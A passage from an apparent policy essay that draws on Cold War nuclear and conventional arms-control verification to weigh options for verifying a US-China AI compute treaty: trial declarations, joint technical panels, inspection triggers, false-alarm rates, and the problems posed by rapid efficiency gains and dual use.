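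A successful trial could give senators measured error rates to debate before a vote. They could also make a trial a condition of their consent, by barring the president from exchanging ratification documents until the other country had hosted one. But a trial would provide no evidence about secret sites, just as the 1988 explosions did not show either side how to find a test in an undeclared place.

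### Trial declarations

The two governments could also exchange sample declarations before signing. They might start with every data centre above 100 MW, which satellites can usually find. Each side would compare the other's list with its own intelligence and ask about differences while they could still change the text. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar exchange of confidential annual reports.

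The Vienna talks show the risk of exchanging only totals. If China declared 2 million H100-equivalents and American intelligence estimated 3 million, the two sides could argue for years about smuggled chips and Huawei's output. If they also exchanged lists of sites and could visit a few chosen at random, each side could check some of what the other had declared. They would also have to agree on a unit for counting chips.

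If a treaty exempted military data centres, a government could transfer commercial chips to its defence ministry, much as the Soviet Union transferred tanks to its naval infantry in the conventional forces dispute. MIRI's draft counts chips at such sites but allows lighter inspection there, which would create a similar temptation. Negotiators could copy the 1991 solution by counting all chips regardless of owner and separately capping the number at sensitive sites. A state could then protect some sites from inspectors, but the cap would limit how many chips it could keep there.

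### A joint technical panel

Daley wants the two countries to start their joint tests of monitoring equipment before their negotiating positions become fixed. Independent scientists would repeat the tests, and a panel that either held security clearances or had both governments' trust would handle the sensitive parts.

One precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which a disarmament conference in Geneva set up in 1976, when governments were still far from agreeing on a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists from both Cold War alliances and from neutral countries worked out how a worldwide network could share data, then tried their designs in large exercises in 1984, 1991 and 1995. Negotiators used much of this work in the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The group shows that rival governments can let their scientists test verification equipment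 before agreeing on a limit.

A panel also cannot guarantee ratification, since the US Senate still rejected the test ban in 1999. Daley accepts that a panel cannot decide how much undetected cheating a government should tolerate. He also thinks two decades is far too long for AI and suggests short testing cycles, which might begin as separate national exercises or unofficial meetings.

Staffing the panel would be difficult too. International nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000, according to *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026). Senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Governments could borrow experts from AI companies, but those experts would be judging rules that affect their employers.

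### Who should inspect, and when

Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 ways of checking compliance in 33 treaties, using a database at Uppsala University. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases. In treaties with more than two members, an international organisation supplied the inspectors in 47% of cases. These organisations used remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors, eight to nine times as often as countries that inspected each other.

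They therefore propose a new international body for a multilateral AI treaty. It would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud services, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. Some inspections would start automatically, because states have historically avoided accusing a suspected violator that had a powerful ally. MIRI's draft depends on accusations and lets China or the United States veto inspections on its own territory, so automatic triggers would be a large change to it.

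Under the Threshold Test Ban's automatic trigger, either side could inspect any of the other's tests above 35 kilotons, about 23% of the limit, without first making an accusation. An AI treaty with a limit of 10^25 FLOP could similarly allow inspections of every declared run above about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Honest governments would find these visits easier to accept because they would be routine and imply no guilt. A state could still avoid them by understating its runs. The Senate Intelligence Committee accepted the same weakness in 1990, reasoning that small evasions of the trigger were not large violations of the limit.

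Triggers that respond to unusual readings would be harder to design. If sensors at 1,000 data centres each gave a false alarm on one day in a thousand, there would be about 365 false alarms a year, but MIRI's draft would allow only 20 challenge inspections of each party. The treaty would therefore need a step between the alarm and the visit, such as a request for records, and a state with something to hide would use that step to delay the visit.

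*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), a second Uppsala study, scored the verification rules of 31 agreements from 0 to 100. START I scored highest at 59, followed by New START at 57 and the INF Treaty at 54, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, with many exceptions. Wan and colleagues think political conditions explain the strongest verification systems better than the danger of the weapons does. Washington and Moscow each had the motive and the ability to demand strict inspections from the other.

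That would be encouraging for a treaty between the United States and China, two rivals that could also demand access from each other. But the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which had several parties and limited only Iran, came fourth with 49, so symmetry cannot be the whole explanation. Wan and colleagues also chose the weights behind the scores, and the scores measure what a treaty's rules provide for, not whether anyone detected a violation. Both studies grew out of a two-day research event in April 2026. They cover only agreements that states managed to conclude, so they are better evidence about how treaties have arranged inspections than about which arrangements would persuade rivals to sign.

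For AI, Wan and colleagues expect reporting duties and triggers to be easier to introduce than deep access to models and training data. Baker gives a reason to accept a limited start: the strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones. The two superpowers inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before they allowed inspections of their long-range ones. Senator John Glenn, who had refused to support SALT II without better monitoring, recommended a similar sequence for nuclear tests in 1990. The limit would fall in stages from 15 kilotons to 1, and each side would have to show that it could monitor the next limit before it took effect.

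### Where speed and dual use break the comparison

A gradual approach takes time, and AI changes faster than nuclear explosives did. A limit of 150 kilotons restricted roughly the same weapons in 1990 as in 1974. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the 1997 chemical inspection rules still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 27 in three years, which is about how long the two sides took to get from agreeing on the joint experiment to putting the test ban into force. A limit of 10^25 FLOP would then have to drop to about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP to cover models with the same abilities.

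Even in the seven months that the conventional forces dispute lasted, the compute needed would fall by nearly half. Only the INF dispute, which was about the meaning of words, ended too quickly for this to matter much. AI negotiators would therefore benefit from settling definitions and inspectors' rights in advance. They could also let a technical commission revise the thresholds without a new treaty. US senators might resist that, since in 1990 the Intelligence Committee wanted any important change that a commission made to the test ban's inspection rules to require the Senate's approval.

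Dual use is a harder problem. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast sarin, a nerve agent with no civilian use, with a cluster of AI chips that can train both medical models and cyberweapons. A chemical inspector can check whether a banned substance is present, but an AI inspector may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, a kind of judgement that none of the four Cold War disputes required.

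The Soviet Union, however, wanted to use large nuclear explosions for civilian engineering projects, so the 1974 treaty did not cover them. American negotiators held that a device for digging a canal was essentially the same as a bomb, and in 1976 the two countries signed a companion treaty that set the same 150-kiloton limit for any single peaceful explosion. Inspectors therefore had to measure only an explosion's yield, whatever its purpose. A compute limit could likewise apply to every training run regardless of purpose. The economic cost would be far higher, because many businesses now depend on AI, while few depended on nuclear explosions.
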